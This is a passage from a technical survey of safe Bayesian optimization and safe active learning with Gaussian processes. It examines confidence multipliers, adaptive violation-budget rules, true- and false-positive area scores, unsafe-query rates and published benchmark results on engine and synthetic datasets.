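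The theorem again assumes that the function is random, but does not require it to be normally distributed. At any one step, with confidence 1 − κ in the sampling, the band contains the function at all inputs with probability at least 1 − ν. This guarantee does not cover all steps at once. The probability is also an average over functions, so the guarantee could hold even if the method fails badly for one particular function.

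The guarantee also depends on the user's distribution and on how the program adjusts the functions to the data. According to the paper, this adjustment generally does not give the exact posterior distribution. The sampling can also be demanding, since a pool of 100 inputs with one objective and one safety variable needs about 4,600 functions per step at ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, although a refinement may give tighter bands. The method tuned the controller of a real rotating pendulum without a violation.

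### The case for a fixed multiplier

Given these difficulties, a fixed multiplier can reasonably be defended. Published SafeOpt-type methods have used 2, 3 and 4, and Fiedler and colleagues accept that such a choice can be a useful heuristic, citing successful work on real robots. The computed bound is a guarantee only if the norm limit is right. If the user has to guess that limit, the bound is also a heuristic, and its parameter is harder to understand than a number of standard deviations.

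The experiments support part of this defense. The fixed multiplier of 2 and the guessed norm limit of 2.5 gave almost the same final performance, and both had many violations on the worst function. The guessed norm limit had far fewer violations on average, 0.859% against 3.95% for the fixed multiplier, but nobody would know in advance that 2.5 was a good guess.

Engineers can also tune the multiplier on a simulator or a cheap copy of the system. Fiedler and colleagues object that this tuning is part of the method and that any failures during it count too. They describe SafeOpt in practice as "cautious" optimization, which makes violations less frequent but doesn't rule them out. This suits a robot that can fall over a few times without damage. When a single failure could injure a patient or destroy an engine, past success with √β = 2 on other systems is weak evidence of safety, because the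 violation rate varied widely between functions.

### Updating the multiplier after violations

If some violations are acceptable, the algorithm can use them to adjust the multiplier. Zhang and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2024, and Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, build on it. The user chooses the number of steps T and the largest acceptable share r of unsafe queries. The algorithm keeps a running score Δ and updates it after each query:

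Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + η(err_t − r₀)

Here err_t is 1 if the query was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and η sets how strongly the rule reacts. The target rate r₀ is slightly below r:

r₀ = (rT − 1 − (1 − Δ_1)/η)/(T − 1)

The next multiplier, in the paper's notation, is √β = Φ⁻¹((1 + Δ)/2), with the score Δ clipped to between 0 and 1 in this formula. A score of 0.95 gives a multiplier of 1.96. If the score is 1 or more, the multiplier is infinite and the algorithm may use only inputs already known to be safe.

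Suppose T = 100, r = 0.1, η = 0.5 and the score starts at 0.95, which makes r₀ about 0.09. Each safe query lowers the score by 0.045, so after ten safe queries the score is 0.50 and the multiplier has fallen from 1.96 to 0.67. The test now admits inputs with a 25% chance of being unsafe under the GP. One unsafe query raises the score to 0.96 and the multiplier to 2.01. A second unsafe query right after it would raise the score to 1.41, and the algorithm would have to make ten queries at known safe inputs before it could explore again.

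These pauses keep the number of violations within the limit, here at most 10 in 100 queries. The guarantee requires that the algorithm can tell whether each query was unsafe and always has a safe input to return to. It does not require a correct kernel, a norm limit or a slope limit. Because the multiplier falls after a series of safe queries, the rule tends to use up the violations the user allows. The rule does not help a user who cannot accept any violations, since r₀ is positive only if rT is greater than 1.

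Avery and colleagues extend the rule to cases where nobody can observe whether a query was unsafe. In a drug trial, for example, a new treatment might count as unsafe if the patient does much worse than under standard care, but researchers cannot observe how a patient who receives the new drug would have done under standard care. The method trains a predictor of this missing outcome on some earlier patients, measures its errors on the others, and uses those errors to set an upper limit that the missing outcome stays below with probability 1 − ε. The new treatment must then do well enough compared with this limit, and the algorithm lowers the acceptable violation rate to allow for cases where the limit is wrong.

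This extension needs earlier patients who are comparable to the new ones, or weights that correct for the differences. In tests with a chemical reaction simulator and with film ratings, violations stayed within the chosen rate.

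## Scoring the safe set with true-positive and false-positive areas

The tolerance and the uniform bound limit the errors in a safe set only if their assumptions hold. A benchmark can test whether the errors are limited in practice, because the experimenter knows which inputs in the pool are truly safe. It can also measure how much of the safe region a run has found, which neither the tolerance nor the bound guarantees.

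### Four kinds of input

The safety test is a classifier. If "positive" means "certified safe", every input in the pool is one of four kinds:

- a true positive is certified and safe
- a false positive is certified but unsafe
- a false negative is safe but not certified
- a true negative is unsafe and not certified.

A false positive is much more serious than a false negative because the loop may query it at any time and damage the system. A false negative only reduces coverage, since the loop cannot learn anything there directly.

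Li and colleagues track two numbers during a run. Writing |A| for the number of inputs in a set A, they are

TP area = |S_N ∩ S_true| / |pool|

FP area = |S_N ∩ (pool \ S_true)| / |pool|

The true-positive (TP) area is the fraction of the whole pool that is certified and safe, and the false-positive (FP) area is the fraction that is certified but unsafe.

Suppose a pool has 5,000 inputs, of which 2,500 are truly safe. The model certifies 2,050 inputs, and 50 of these are unsafe.

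| | Truly safe | Truly unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 2,000 | 50 | 2,050 |
| Not certified | 500 | 2,450 | 2,950 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

These counts give five different scores.

| Score | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP area | 2,000 / 5,000 | 0.40 | How much of the pool is correctly certified? |
| Recall | 2,000 / 2,500 | 0.80 | How much of the safe region has the run found? |
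| FP area | 50 / 5,000 | 0.01 | How much of the pool is wrongly certified? |
| Textbook false-positive rate | 50 / 2,500 | 0.02 | How many of the unsafe inputs pass the test? |
| Unsafe share of S_N | 50 / 2,050 | 0.024 | How likely is a randomly chosen certified input to be unsafe? |

The main figure in Li and colleagues' paper labels the two areas "TP rate" and "FP rate", but in most of statistics the true-positive rate means recall. A reader who mistook the true-positive area of 0.40 for recall would conclude that the run missed 60% of the safe region, when it missed only 20%.

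The highest possible TP area is the safe share of the pool, which is 0.50 here. Li and colleagues mark this maximum with a black line in their plots. Dividing the TP area by the safe share gives recall, and dividing the FP area by the unsafe share gives the usual false-positive rate. In their two engine benchmarks, about 53% and 65% of the inputs are safe, so a TP area of 0.40 would mean a recall of 0.76 in the first and 0.62 in the second.

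The areas also depend on which inputs the experimenter includes in the pool. If we add 5,000 unsafe inputs and the model certifies none of them, the TP area falls from 0.40 to 0.20, the FP area from 0.01 to 0.005, and the textbook false-positive rate from 2% to 0.7%. Recall and the unsafe share of S_N stay the same. Areas are therefore suitable for comparing methods only on the same pool.

The query loop removes measured inputs from the pool, which can distort the scores when they are reproduced. If a program counts S_N on the shrinking pool but divides by the original pool size, 100 safe queries lower the TP area by up to 0.02 in a pool of 5,000, even though the run has not lost that coverage.

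Counting inputs measures area only if the pool covers the space evenly, and it leaves out everything between the pool inputs. *A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes* (2026) certifies points on a grid, then uses a Lipschitz constant to extend the certificates to the continuous space around them. Without such a step, a narrow strip between two certified inputs could be unsafe even if the FP area is zero.

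### What the tolerance implies

Let p(x) be the model's probability that x is unsafe. With one safety variable and a lower limit, every input in S_N has p(x) ≤ α. If the model is right, the expected number of unsafe inputs in S_N is the sum of these probabilities:

E[number of false positives] = Σ p(x) over x in S_N ≤ α |S_N|

This holds even though the safety values at neighboring inputs are correlated, because an expected count is always the sum of the individual probabilities. Dividing by |S_N| and by the pool size gives

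expected unsafe share of S_N ≤ α

expected FP area ≤ α × |S_N| / |pool|

With J safety variables, the bound uses Jα instead of α. In the example, √β = 2 would limit the expected number of false positives to 0.02275 × 2,050, or about 47, which is an FP area of 0.0093. The actual count of 50 is slightly higher.

One such result does not prove that the model is wrong, because false positives tend to come in patches. Suppose 500 neighboring inputs each have a 2% chance of being unsafe, and they are either all safe or all unsafe. The expected number of false positives is 10, but 98% of the functions that fit the data would give none and 2% would give 500. Checking the bound therefore requires runs on many different functions.

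The bound is loose because it treats every certified input as if it lay at the edge of the safe set. If the average probability of being unsafe over S_N were 0.5%, the expected number of false positives under the model would be about 10. A count regularly near 50 would then suggest a problem, even though it is close to the limit of 47.

The tolerance α sets no lower limit on recall. It restricts only which points the model certifies as safe, so a safe set that contains only the seeds can satisfy any tolerance.

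The tolerance α does not limit the textbook false-positive rate either, because that rate divides by the number of unsafe inputs in the pool. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 inputs are unsafe and the model certifies 4,000 as safe. If 91 of those 4,000 are unsafe, the unsafe share is 2.275%, exactly the tolerance, but the false-positive rate is 91%. This is likely to confuse readers who know α as the significance level of a statistical test, where it does limit the false-positive rate.

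If a uniform bound holds, the FP area is zero. *A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes* proves this for its grid, with an upper limit instead of a lower one. Under the pointwise test, the average FP area can be small but positive.

### The price in recall

Both areas shrink when the multiplier grows, since a stricter test certifies fewer inputs. How much recall drops depends on the problem. In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the drop in a related task. Their safe set consists of starting states from which a controller can keep a system out of an unsafe region. They modeled the system's motion with a GP from 100 noise-free observations. Because they drew the true motion from the same GP, they could compute the true safe set.

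They choose a multiplier so that the band contains the true motion for all states and controls at once, except with a probability Δ. One way of doing this uses the Borell-TIS inequality, which also appeared in the test for safe paths. It sets the multiplier to the expected size of the largest standardized error plus √(2 log(1/Δ)). The other draws many possible motions from the GP, finds the largest standardized error of each on a grid, and takes a high quantile of those errors. (The paper writes the multiplier √β as β.)

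| Allowed failure probability Δ | √β from the inequality | Recall | √β from sampling | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.48 | 69.8% | 4.26 | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 6.45 | 63.0% | 4.73 | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 7.33 | 54.5% | 5.32 | 70.9% |
| 0.001 | 8.02 | 48.7% | 5.63 | 68.3% |

The data are the same in every row, so the differences in recall come only from the multiplier. With sampling, reducing the failure probability from 50% to 0.1% lowers recall by about 10 percentage points. With the inequality, recall starts lower and the same reduction lowers it by 21 points.

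The inequality is far more cautious than the user requires. With Δ = 0.5, the target probability was 50%, but the inequality's band contained the true motion with an estimated probability of 99.7%. Sampling came close to every target, but its guarantee covers only the grid. These results come from a single system with a correct model, so they do not show how overcautious the inequality would be in other settings.

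### Li and colleagues' benchmark

Li and colleagues compare five methods on six datasets, each with one safety variable. They use β = 4 throughout, which gives a multiplier of 2.

| Dataset | Inputs | Pool size | Seed points | Queries | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP1D | 1 | 5,000 | 10 | 50 | at least 0 |
| GP2D | 2 | 5,000 | 20 | 100 | at least 0 |
| Branin | 2 | 5,000 | 20 | 100 | at least 0 |
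| Hartmann3 | 3 | 5,000 | 20 | 100 | at least 0 |
| PEngine | 2 | 3,000 | 20 | 100 | at most 1.0 |
| GEngine | 13 | 10,000 | 20 | 200 | −1.5 to 0.5 |

GP1D and GP2D use functions drawn from a GP, while Branin and Hartmann3 are standard test functions. PEngine is the engine prototype from the opening example. GEngine contains recordings from a real engine. Its 13 inputs include past settings, and its safety variable is a normalized temperature.

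The baseline is ordinary SAL, which learns only from the system under study. The other four methods also use between 100 and 500 measurements from a related system, called the source. One of them, based on Rothfuss et al. (2022), uses the source data to choose the GP's parameters in advance and then keeps them fixed.

The remaining three are Li and colleagues' transfer methods, which model both systems jointly. Two treat the new system's function as the source function plus a correction. One of these fits the source parameters once, to save time, while the other refits all parameters during the run. The third represents both functions as weighted combinations of shared hidden functions, which is more flexible but adds parameters.

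All the methods in this benchmark certify inputs by the noisy test, but on every dataset except GEngine, Li and colleagues score the resulting safe sets against noise-free values, so certification and scoring use slightly different definitions of safety.

The mismatch should reduce the FP area, because the noisy test is stricter. Where σ equals the noise standard deviation, an input that just passes the noisy test has a mean 2.83 noise-free standard deviations inside the limit. The chance that its true value is unsafe is 0.23%, a tenth of α. The noisy test also keeps recall slightly below 100%, because it never accepts inputs in a strip along the boundary. This has little effect on the synthetic datasets, where the noise standard deviation is only 0.01 and the strip covers only safety values below 0.02.

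GEngine has only noisy recordings, so the ground truth is whether the recorded temperature met the limits. Even a model that predicted the true temperatures perfectly could have some false positives, because noise would push a few readings past the limits. Li and colleagues also compute the scores for this dataset on a separate test set instead of the pool. The "areas" are shares of the test recordings, so settings the engineers recorded often count more than rare ones.

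PEngine's ground truth comes from a simulated engine. The original measurements did not hold two other engine settings constant, so Li and colleagues trained a GP on the recordings and used its mean predictions as the truth. These predictions form a smooth function of the kind that the safety models handle best. On held-out recordings, the simulator's temperature predictions had a typical error of about 0.25, on a scale where the limit is 1.0. A near-zero FP area on this dataset is therefore weaker evidence about the real engine than about the simulator.

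### What the area curves show

On GP1D, GP2D and Branin, the transfer methods reached much larger TP areas than SAL and the Rothfuss method, while their FP areas stayed small. These datasets have separate safe regions, and SAL and the Rothfuss method mostly stayed in the region where they started.

The experimental design favors transfer because Li and colleagues kept only functions with at least two separate safe regions, each of which overlapped a safe region of the source by more than 5% of the space. The curves show that transfer can find such regions when the source contains evidence of them, but not how often a real source would contain such evidence.

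On Hartmann3 and PEngine, the transfer methods covered the safe region with fewer queries, but SAL eventually covered it too. The final TP areas alone would not show this advantage. Li and colleagues infer that these two datasets probably have no clearly separated safe regions.

The clearest failure of the safety model was on GEngine, where the more flexible transfer method at first certified too many unsafe inputs as safe. Its false positives fell only after a second refit at query 100. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting, because with 13 input variables the method has many parameters to estimate from little data. The two transfer methods with a simple correction found the safe set with far fewer queries than the other methods, and their false-positive scores were equal or better.

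The quality of the model changed during that period, while the multiplier stayed at 2 and so kept the nominal tolerance constant. The benchmark refits the GEngine models only every 50 queries to save time, so a poor fit can stay in use for 50 queries.

The source data also affect coverage. In a further test on Branin, TP areas grew with the number of source measurements but leveled off at around 100. Using three sources worked much better than using one.

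These results suggest that FP areas are usually small with a multiplier of 2, but they do not directly test the expected-error bound. The bound averages over functions, and only GP1D and GP2D use many different target functions. On Branin and Hartmann3, the source function changes between runs but the target function stays the same. The plots also show averages over runs, so the mean FP area could be small even if a few runs had a large unsafe patch.

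The areas also do not measure how often the loop queried unsafe inputs, because its queries are not a random sample of the safe set. Li and colleagues report that rate separately.

### Scores in other papers

Tebbe and colleagues use a score called health coverage, which is ordinary accuracy: the share of the whole domain that a classifier correctly labels as safe or unsafe. But their classifier uses only the predicted mean, not σ. An input with a mean 0.1 above the threshold and a σ of 1 counts as predicted safe, although its probability of being safe under the model is only 54%, which is too low to certify it at a strict tolerance.

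Health coverage therefore measures how well the GP has located the boundary, not how well the safety test works. On the fuel injection system, Tebbe and colleagues attribute most of their method's lower prediction error to better health coverage. This makes sense for a learning task, but health coverage can be high even when the safe set is tiny or includes many unsafe points.

Accuracy is also misleading when safe inputs are rare. If 90% of the pool is unsafe, an empty safe set is 90% accurate. In the example with 5,000 inputs, the accuracy of S_N is (2,000 + 2,450)/5,000, or 89%.

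Some papers report only the size of the safe set. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the certified set grew by about 27.7% over twelve iterations while the average σ fell from 0.177 to 0.052. Size can be measured without ground truth, but it is the sum of the TP and FP areas, so it increases by the same amount whether the newly certified inputs are safe or unsafe.

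That paper uses "coverage" differently, to mean the share of test points whose values fall within the model's 95% intervals. This share rose from 37% to 100% during the run. The intervals were much too narrow at the start, so the early certificates were unreliable and the safe set's initial size is a doubtful baseline for measuring growth. By the end, the intervals were probably somewhat too wide.

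Work on SafeOpt-type methods often measures coverage against the reachable set instead of the true safe set, which can change a run's score. In the earlier example where q fell in a straight line, certifying every reachable input gives 100% coverage of the reachable set but only 86% recall of the true safe set.

In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) define the reachable set without a Lipschitz constant. Starting from the seed, they repeatedly add the inputs that every well-behaved GP would certify given the safety values in the current set to within ε. They prove that, on a finite pool, their method eventually certifies this whole set with probability at least 1 − δ. In a simulated pendulum task with two controller parameters, their figures show the certified set growing until it fills the true safe set, but they give no percentages.

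Their safe set, like SafeOpt's, never shrinks, so its TP and FP areas cannot fall during a run. The pointwise test that Li and colleagues use can remove points from the safe set, so both areas can fall.

*Level-set estimation* is the related problem of finding where a function lies above a threshold when any input may be measured. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos et al., 2013) applies it to mapping the parts of a lake where algae exceed a chosen level. The algorithm sorts inputs into above, below and unclassified, and measures the most ambiguous unclassified input. Since no measurement is dangerous, the algorithm can continue until it has classified every input.

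Studies of this problem commonly use the *F1 score*, which combines recall with precision, the share of inputs classified as positive that are truly positive. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. In the example, the score is 4,000/4,550, or 0.88.

F1 weights false positives and false negatives equally, which is reasonable for a lake but not for an engine. Suppose another model labels 2,450 of the 2,500 safe inputs and 624 unsafe inputs as safe. Its F1 score is also 0.88, but about 20% of its safe set is unsafe, compared with 2.4% for the original model. Reporting the TP and FP areas separately shows this difference.

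None of these counts reflects how badly an input violates the limit. In their theory, Gotovos and colleagues use a misclassification loss that depends on how far a wrongly classified value lies from the threshold, and they judge a result by the largest loss in the pool. For a safe set, such a loss would be higher for 50 false positives that would destroy the engine than for 50 just past the limit.

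### When the truth is unknown

On a real system, nobody can calculate TP and FP areas during the run, because that requires knowing whether each pool input is safe. The method measures only a few inputs, and it chooses them from those it has already certified as safe. Measuring the rest would mean running the experiments that the method is supposed to avoid. Benchmarks instead get the safety labels from formulas, simulators or old recordings that already include unsafe operation.

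The size of S_N is always available, and summing p(x) over S_N gives an estimate of how many of its inputs are unsafe. Recall could be estimated similarly, by dividing the model's expected number of safe inputs in S_N by its expected number in the whole pool, but this estimate depends heavily on the prior.

In the example, suppose the model gives an expected number of 2,040 safe inputs among the 2,050 certified ones. Suppose also that T = 0, the prior standard deviation is 1, and the other 2,950 inputs are far from all the data, so their estimated safety comes from the prior rather than from measurements. With a prior mean of 0, half of these unexplored inputs are expected to be safe, and the estimated recall is 58%. With a prior mean of −2, only 67 of them are expected to be safe, and the estimated recall is 97%. The true recall is 80%.

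An alternative is to report a range. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) uses a pessimistic and an optimistic safe set, much as GoOSE does. If the confidence bands hold, the true safe set contains the pessimistic set and lies within the optimistic one, so recall is at least the size of the pessimistic set divided by the size of the optimistic set.

For instance, if 2,000 inputs are in the pessimistic set and 3,500 in the optimistic set, recall is at least 57%. Early in a run, the optimistic set usually includes nearly the whole pool, so the lower limit is uninformative. It rises as measurements rule inputs in or out. But if the bands are wrong, the true safe set may not lie between the two sets, so the range does not protect against an overconfident model.

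A calibration check can reveal overconfidence. The user records the model's 95% interval for the next reading before each query, then calculates the share of readings that fell inside their intervals. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* recommends recalibrating σ or using a larger multiplier if this share is below 95%. On a real system, the check covers only the inputs the run has queried, so good results do not show that the model is right about other inputs.

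If some additional risk is acceptable, the user can also estimate the unsafe share of S_N by measuring inputs drawn from it at random. If 100 such inputs are all safe, the unsafe share is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Estimating recall this way also requires random measurements outside S_N. A simulator or a cheap copy of the system can supply these, but the resulting recall applies to the real system only to the extent that their safe regions match.

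## Counting unsafe queries

The true-positive (TP) and false-positive (FP) areas describe the inputs that a run could query, but the damage comes from the queries it makes. We can count unsafe queries in two ways. The *unsafe-query rate* is the share of all queries that turned out unsafe. The *run violation rate* is the share of complete runs that contain at least one unsafe query.

### Two rates from the same runs

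Suppose a benchmark has 50 runs of 50 queries each, and 50 of the 2,500 queries are unsafe. The unsafe-query rate is 2%, but the run violation rate depends on how the unsafe queries are spread over the runs.

| Where the 50 unsafe queries fall | Unsafe-query rate | Run violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All in one run | 2% | 2% |
| At random | 2% | about 64% |
| One in each run | 2% | 100% |

A published result shows a similar gap between the share of queries that are unsafe and the share of runs with a violation. On the Branin test function, Li and colleagues' most flexible transfer method made 25 runs of 100 queries, and 0.7% of the queries were unsafe, which is 17 or 18 in total. The paper gives the average safe share with a margin of ±0.0009. If this is the standard error over the 25 runs, as in the paper's plots, the runs differed so little that none can have had more than one unsafe query,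 which means about 70% of them contained a violation.

The unsafe-query rate is the better measure if each violation only forces a restart, because the total harm grows with the number of unsafe queries. If a single violation can destroy the engine, the user needs the run violation rate. Fiedler and colleagues call an algorithm safe only if it makes no unsafe query in its whole run, and the violation rates they report, such as 3.95% for a fixed multiplier of 2, are percentages of runs.

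The tolerance α limits the expected unsafe-query rate, while a uniform bound limits the run violation rate. A 4% violation rate in one paper may be much better or worse than 4% in another if the papers report different rates.

### A small false-positive area with many unsafe queries

In the example pool of 5,000 inputs, the model certified 2,050, of which 50 were unsafe. The FP area was only 0.01, and 2.4% of the certified inputs were unsafe. But if the run makes all its queries among 200 inputs near the edge of the safe set, and 40 of the 50 unsafe inputs are there, about 20% of its queries would be unsafe.

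Safe active learning (SAL) tends to query near the edge of the safe set because its entropy rule picks the certified input with the largest σ. Other rules stay further inside. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer compare the entropy rule with one that minimizes the average remaining variance across the input space. After one measurement at the center of the interval from −1 to 1, the entropy rule picks an endpoint next, while the averaging rule picks a point about 0.53 from the center.

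The choice of rule can change the unsafe-query rate even when the safety test stays the same. In a simulation of the fuel injection system, Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer required a safe probability of 0.977 for every query. The share of unsafe points was 2.5% with the entropy rule and 0.8% with a version of the averaging rule adapted to systems with memory.

Unsafe queries can also reduce the FP area. A reading below the threshold lowers the predicted mean at nearby inputs, which removes many of them from the safe set. A run can therefore end with a small FP area partly because it queried several unsafe inputs.

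The FP score and the share of unsafe queries can rank methods differently. On the real engine recordings (GEngine), Li and colleagues' two simpler transfer methods had FP scores at least as good as plain SAL's, but 6.4% and 5.3% of their queries were unsafe, compared with 4.6% for SAL.

### Does selection break the tolerance?

The warning from Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer, that the points active learning chooses may exceed the tolerance, applies only if the GP's predictions are wrong.

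Let D be all the data collected before a query. The rule uses only D, so D determines the next input x. If the GP is correct, the probability that x is unsafe given D is the one the GP predicts. This probability is at most α because the rule may choose only from the safe set. The limit holds for every possible D, so it also holds on average over D. Over N queries, the expected number of unsafe ones is therefore at most Nα.

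The argument does not require the queries to be independent or to resemble random draws. It holds even for a rule that picks the riskiest input in the safe set. Zimmer and colleagues use the same step in their proof for a whole run. They note that even if the safety function is fixed, the safety value at the next query is random because earlier noisy readings determine the query's location.

Selecting queries by their uncertainty raises the rate of unsafe queries above the rate for an average certified input. In the example with one engine setting, the only reading is at x = 0, and the safe set extends to x = 0.66 with √β = 2. If f is also the safety variable, SAL queries the edge of this set, where σ is largest. The table compares that query with the average over the safe set, both when the model's length scale of 1 is correct and when the true length scale is 0.5.

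| True length scale | Average unsafe probability in the safe set | Unsafe probability at the queried input |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as the model assumes | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | about 7% | 25% |

With the correct model, selection raises the risk from 0.3% for the average certified input to 2.3% for the queried input, which is still within the tolerance. With the wrong length scale, even the average certified input exceeds the tolerance, and the queried input has more than ten times the allowed risk. The error in σ matters most far from the data, where the entropy rule places the next query.

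A model whose unsafe probabilities are right only on average can understate the risk of the queries actually chosen. Suppose it gives 1,000 inputs an unsafe probability of 2.275% each, but the true probability is zero for half of them and 4.55% for the other half. A query drawn at random from these inputs would have the stated risk, but a rule that happens to favor the riskier half would raise it to as much as 4.55%. The warning from Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer applies to such models, which probably include most fitted models.

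An unsafe-query rate that exceeds α by more than chance would explain therefore points to an error in the model. The kernel may be unsuitable, or the program may have fitted the kernel's parameters to too little data. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer note that refitting the parameters strongly affects safety when data are scarce, although in their experience it still works better than keeping them fixed.

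### Results at a tolerance of 2.275%

Li and colleagues counted the unsafe queries of all five methods in their benchmark, each with β = 4 (√β = 2). They report the share of safe queries, and the unsafe-query rates given here are one minus that share.

| Method | GP1D | GP2D | Branin | Hartmann3 | GEngine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAL | 0.5% | 4.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Parameters learned from source data, then fixed | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0% | 16.0% | 23.5% |
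| Simple transfer, source parameters fixed | 1.4% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Simple transfer, all parameters refitted | 2.1% | 4.8% | 0.04% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| Flexible transfer | 1.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 9.0% |

On the sixth dataset, PEngine, every query was safe.

All five methods exceeded the 2.275% tolerance for unsafe queries on GP2D, Hartmann3 and GEngine, although Li and colleagues describe all the methods as safe based on these results. A method with 23.5% unsafe queries exceeds the tolerance by a factor of ten and averages 47 violations per 200-query run. The rates are still far below what unrestricted random queries would produce, since 35% to 65% of the inputs in these problems are unsafe.

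The method with fixed parameters gives the clearest evidence about the cause. It used the same safety test, multiplier and entropy rule as SAL, and differed mainly in that new readings could not correct its GP parameters. Fixing the parameters did no harm on Branin, but on Hartmann3 and GEngine it raised the unsafe-query rate to about five times that of SAL.

Li and colleagues note that methods that learn parameters from other systems normally use several source systems, but here there was only one. The test is therefore not a fair one of such methods in general. It does show, as Schillinger's simulated fuel system did, that the same multiplier can give very different risks.

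Plain SAL's excess is smaller. On GP2D, SAL made about 210 unsafe queries in 50 runs of 100 queries, whereas about 114 would be expected if every query were at the limit. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although the runs used only ten different functions and so are not fully independent.

GP2D's functions are drawn from a GP, but each is the sum of two parts with different length scales, while SAL fits a single kernel. Li and colleagues also discarded functions without at least two separate safe regions, so the remaining functions are not typical draws from the GP and may cross the threshold more often. Even a model with the correct kernel could therefore exceed the tolerance.

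GEngine has both an upper and a lower limit, so an input can pass both tests with a probability of being unsafe of up to 4.55%. This hardly changes the comparison in practice. Li and colleagues explain that the lower limit matters only for outliers. Most inputs are at risk only from high temperatures, so the appropriate bound for them is 2.275%.

On GEngine, the flexible transfer method, a linear model of coregionalization, made an average of 18 unsafe queries out of 200, or 9.0%, probably because it was overconfident before its second refit at query 100. The overall rate does not show when the unsafe queries occurred. If all 18 came before that refit, the rate was 18% in the first half of the run and zero in the second.

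### Errors in counting

The count should exclude the seed data, because an expert chose those points to be safe. If a run has 20 seed points and 100 queries, and 5 of the queries are unsafe, the unsafe-query rate is 5%. Adding the seeds to the denominator lowers it to 4.2%. The error is larger early in a run. With one unsafe query among the first ten, the rate is 10%, but including the seeds lowers it to 3.3%. Li and colleagues leave the seeds out of their table.

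Their plots of the rate during a run can also mislead, because they divide the number of unsafe queries so far by the number planned for the whole run. If one of the first two queries is unsafe and 50 are planned, the plotted value is 2%, although half of the queries so far were unsafe. The curve can never fall, and it equals the true rate only at the end. Its slope is more informative, since the curve is steep where many queries are unsafe.

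When an experiment follows a path, the share of unsafe queries depends on whether paths or points are counted. Zimmer and colleagues count a ramp as unsafe if any of its five points is unsafe. If 2% of ramps are unsafe and each unsafe ramp has one unsafe point, 0.4% of points are unsafe.

Sensor noise can make a safe query look unsafe. Suppose T = 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At a safe input with a true safety value of 0.15, about 7% of readings fall below zero. Noise can also hide real violations. At a true value of −0.05, about 31% of readings are above zero. As with the safety test, the count should use the readings if a reading can trigger the harm. Otherwise, it should use the true values where a benchmark has them.

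Li and colleagues define a safe query in two ways, by the ground truth and by the measurement. The difference matters mainly on GEngine, where the ground truth is noisy and some queries counted as unsafe may have been at safe inputs.

A single run is usually too short to show whether a method meets its tolerance. These are exact 95% confidence intervals for the unsafe-query rate, assuming independent queries.

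| Unsafe queries | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 2% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 5 of 100 | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

With 100 queries, the intervals for unsafe-query rates of 2% and 5% overlap between 1.6% and 7.0%, so 100 queries are too few to distinguish the two rates. With 1,000 queries, the intervals no longer overlap. The intervals should be wider if unsafe queries come in clusters, for example when a run makes several on the same side of the safe set before new observations correct the model.

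Testing the tolerance does not require assuming independence. If the model is correct and each query has at most a 2.275% chance of being unsafe, the chance of six or more unsafe queries in 100 is at most 2.7%, so six would be a reason to doubt the model. Five would be weaker evidence, since the chance of five or more can be as high as 8%.

### Policies without a safe set

Some methods can be scored only on their queries. In their work on amortized safe active learning, Li and colleagues train a neural network in advance on simulated functions. During the experiment, the network takes the data so far and the number of remaining queries, and returns the next input. It doesn't fit a GP or decide which other inputs are safe, so there is no safe set, and TP and FP areas and recall can't be computed. One could fit a GP to the collected data and derive a safe set from it, but that would evaluate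 the GP rather than the network.

Safety enters through the training score, which for each query is roughly

(information gained) − log max(γ, probability that the query is unsafe)

Here γ = 0.05. Below 5%, reducing the risk further does not improve the score, so only information matters. Above 5%, the score falls as the risk rises. Unlike α, however, γ is not a ceiling, because extra information can offset extra risk. Doubling the unsafe probability from 5% to 10% lowers the score by log 2, and doubling σ increases the entropy by the same amount. The two queries therefore score equally, and with a slightly larger σ the riskier one would score higher.

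The authors tested the method on five tasks with two to seven inputs, including engine recordings and the fuel injection system. On every task, more than 95% of the queries were safe. The method's models were about as accurate as those from GP-based safe active learning on three tasks and slightly worse on two. The method was at least ten times faster than the GP-based methods. On the seven-input fuel system, each query took less than 0.1 seconds, compared with about 8.4 seconds for a GP method designed to be fast.

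The safety result is encouraging but imprecise. Each two-input task has only 150 queries, from five runs of 30. If 5 of them were unsafe, the observed rate would be 3.3%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 7.6%. The 5% target is also easier to meet than the 2.275% tolerance in the earlier benchmark.

The network offers no safety guarantee. Its developers acknowledge this, but respond that the guarantees of GP methods usually depend on well-chosen kernel parameters, which are rarely available in practice. The high unsafe-query rates on GEngine support this response. But unlike the network, which outputs only the query, a GP method also gives the probability that each query is unsafe, and the user can check these probabilities against the outcomes.

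Its safety record also depends on the functions it trained on. The simulated functions were designed to be safe around the center of the input space, and the seed points in all five tasks were also in the center. The measured rates may not hold for a machine whose safe region is in a corner.

Training with γ = 0 made the queries safer but the learned models worse. A conventional method could not run with this setting, because every input would have a nonzero probability of being unsafe, so the safe set would be empty.

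### Systems that change over time

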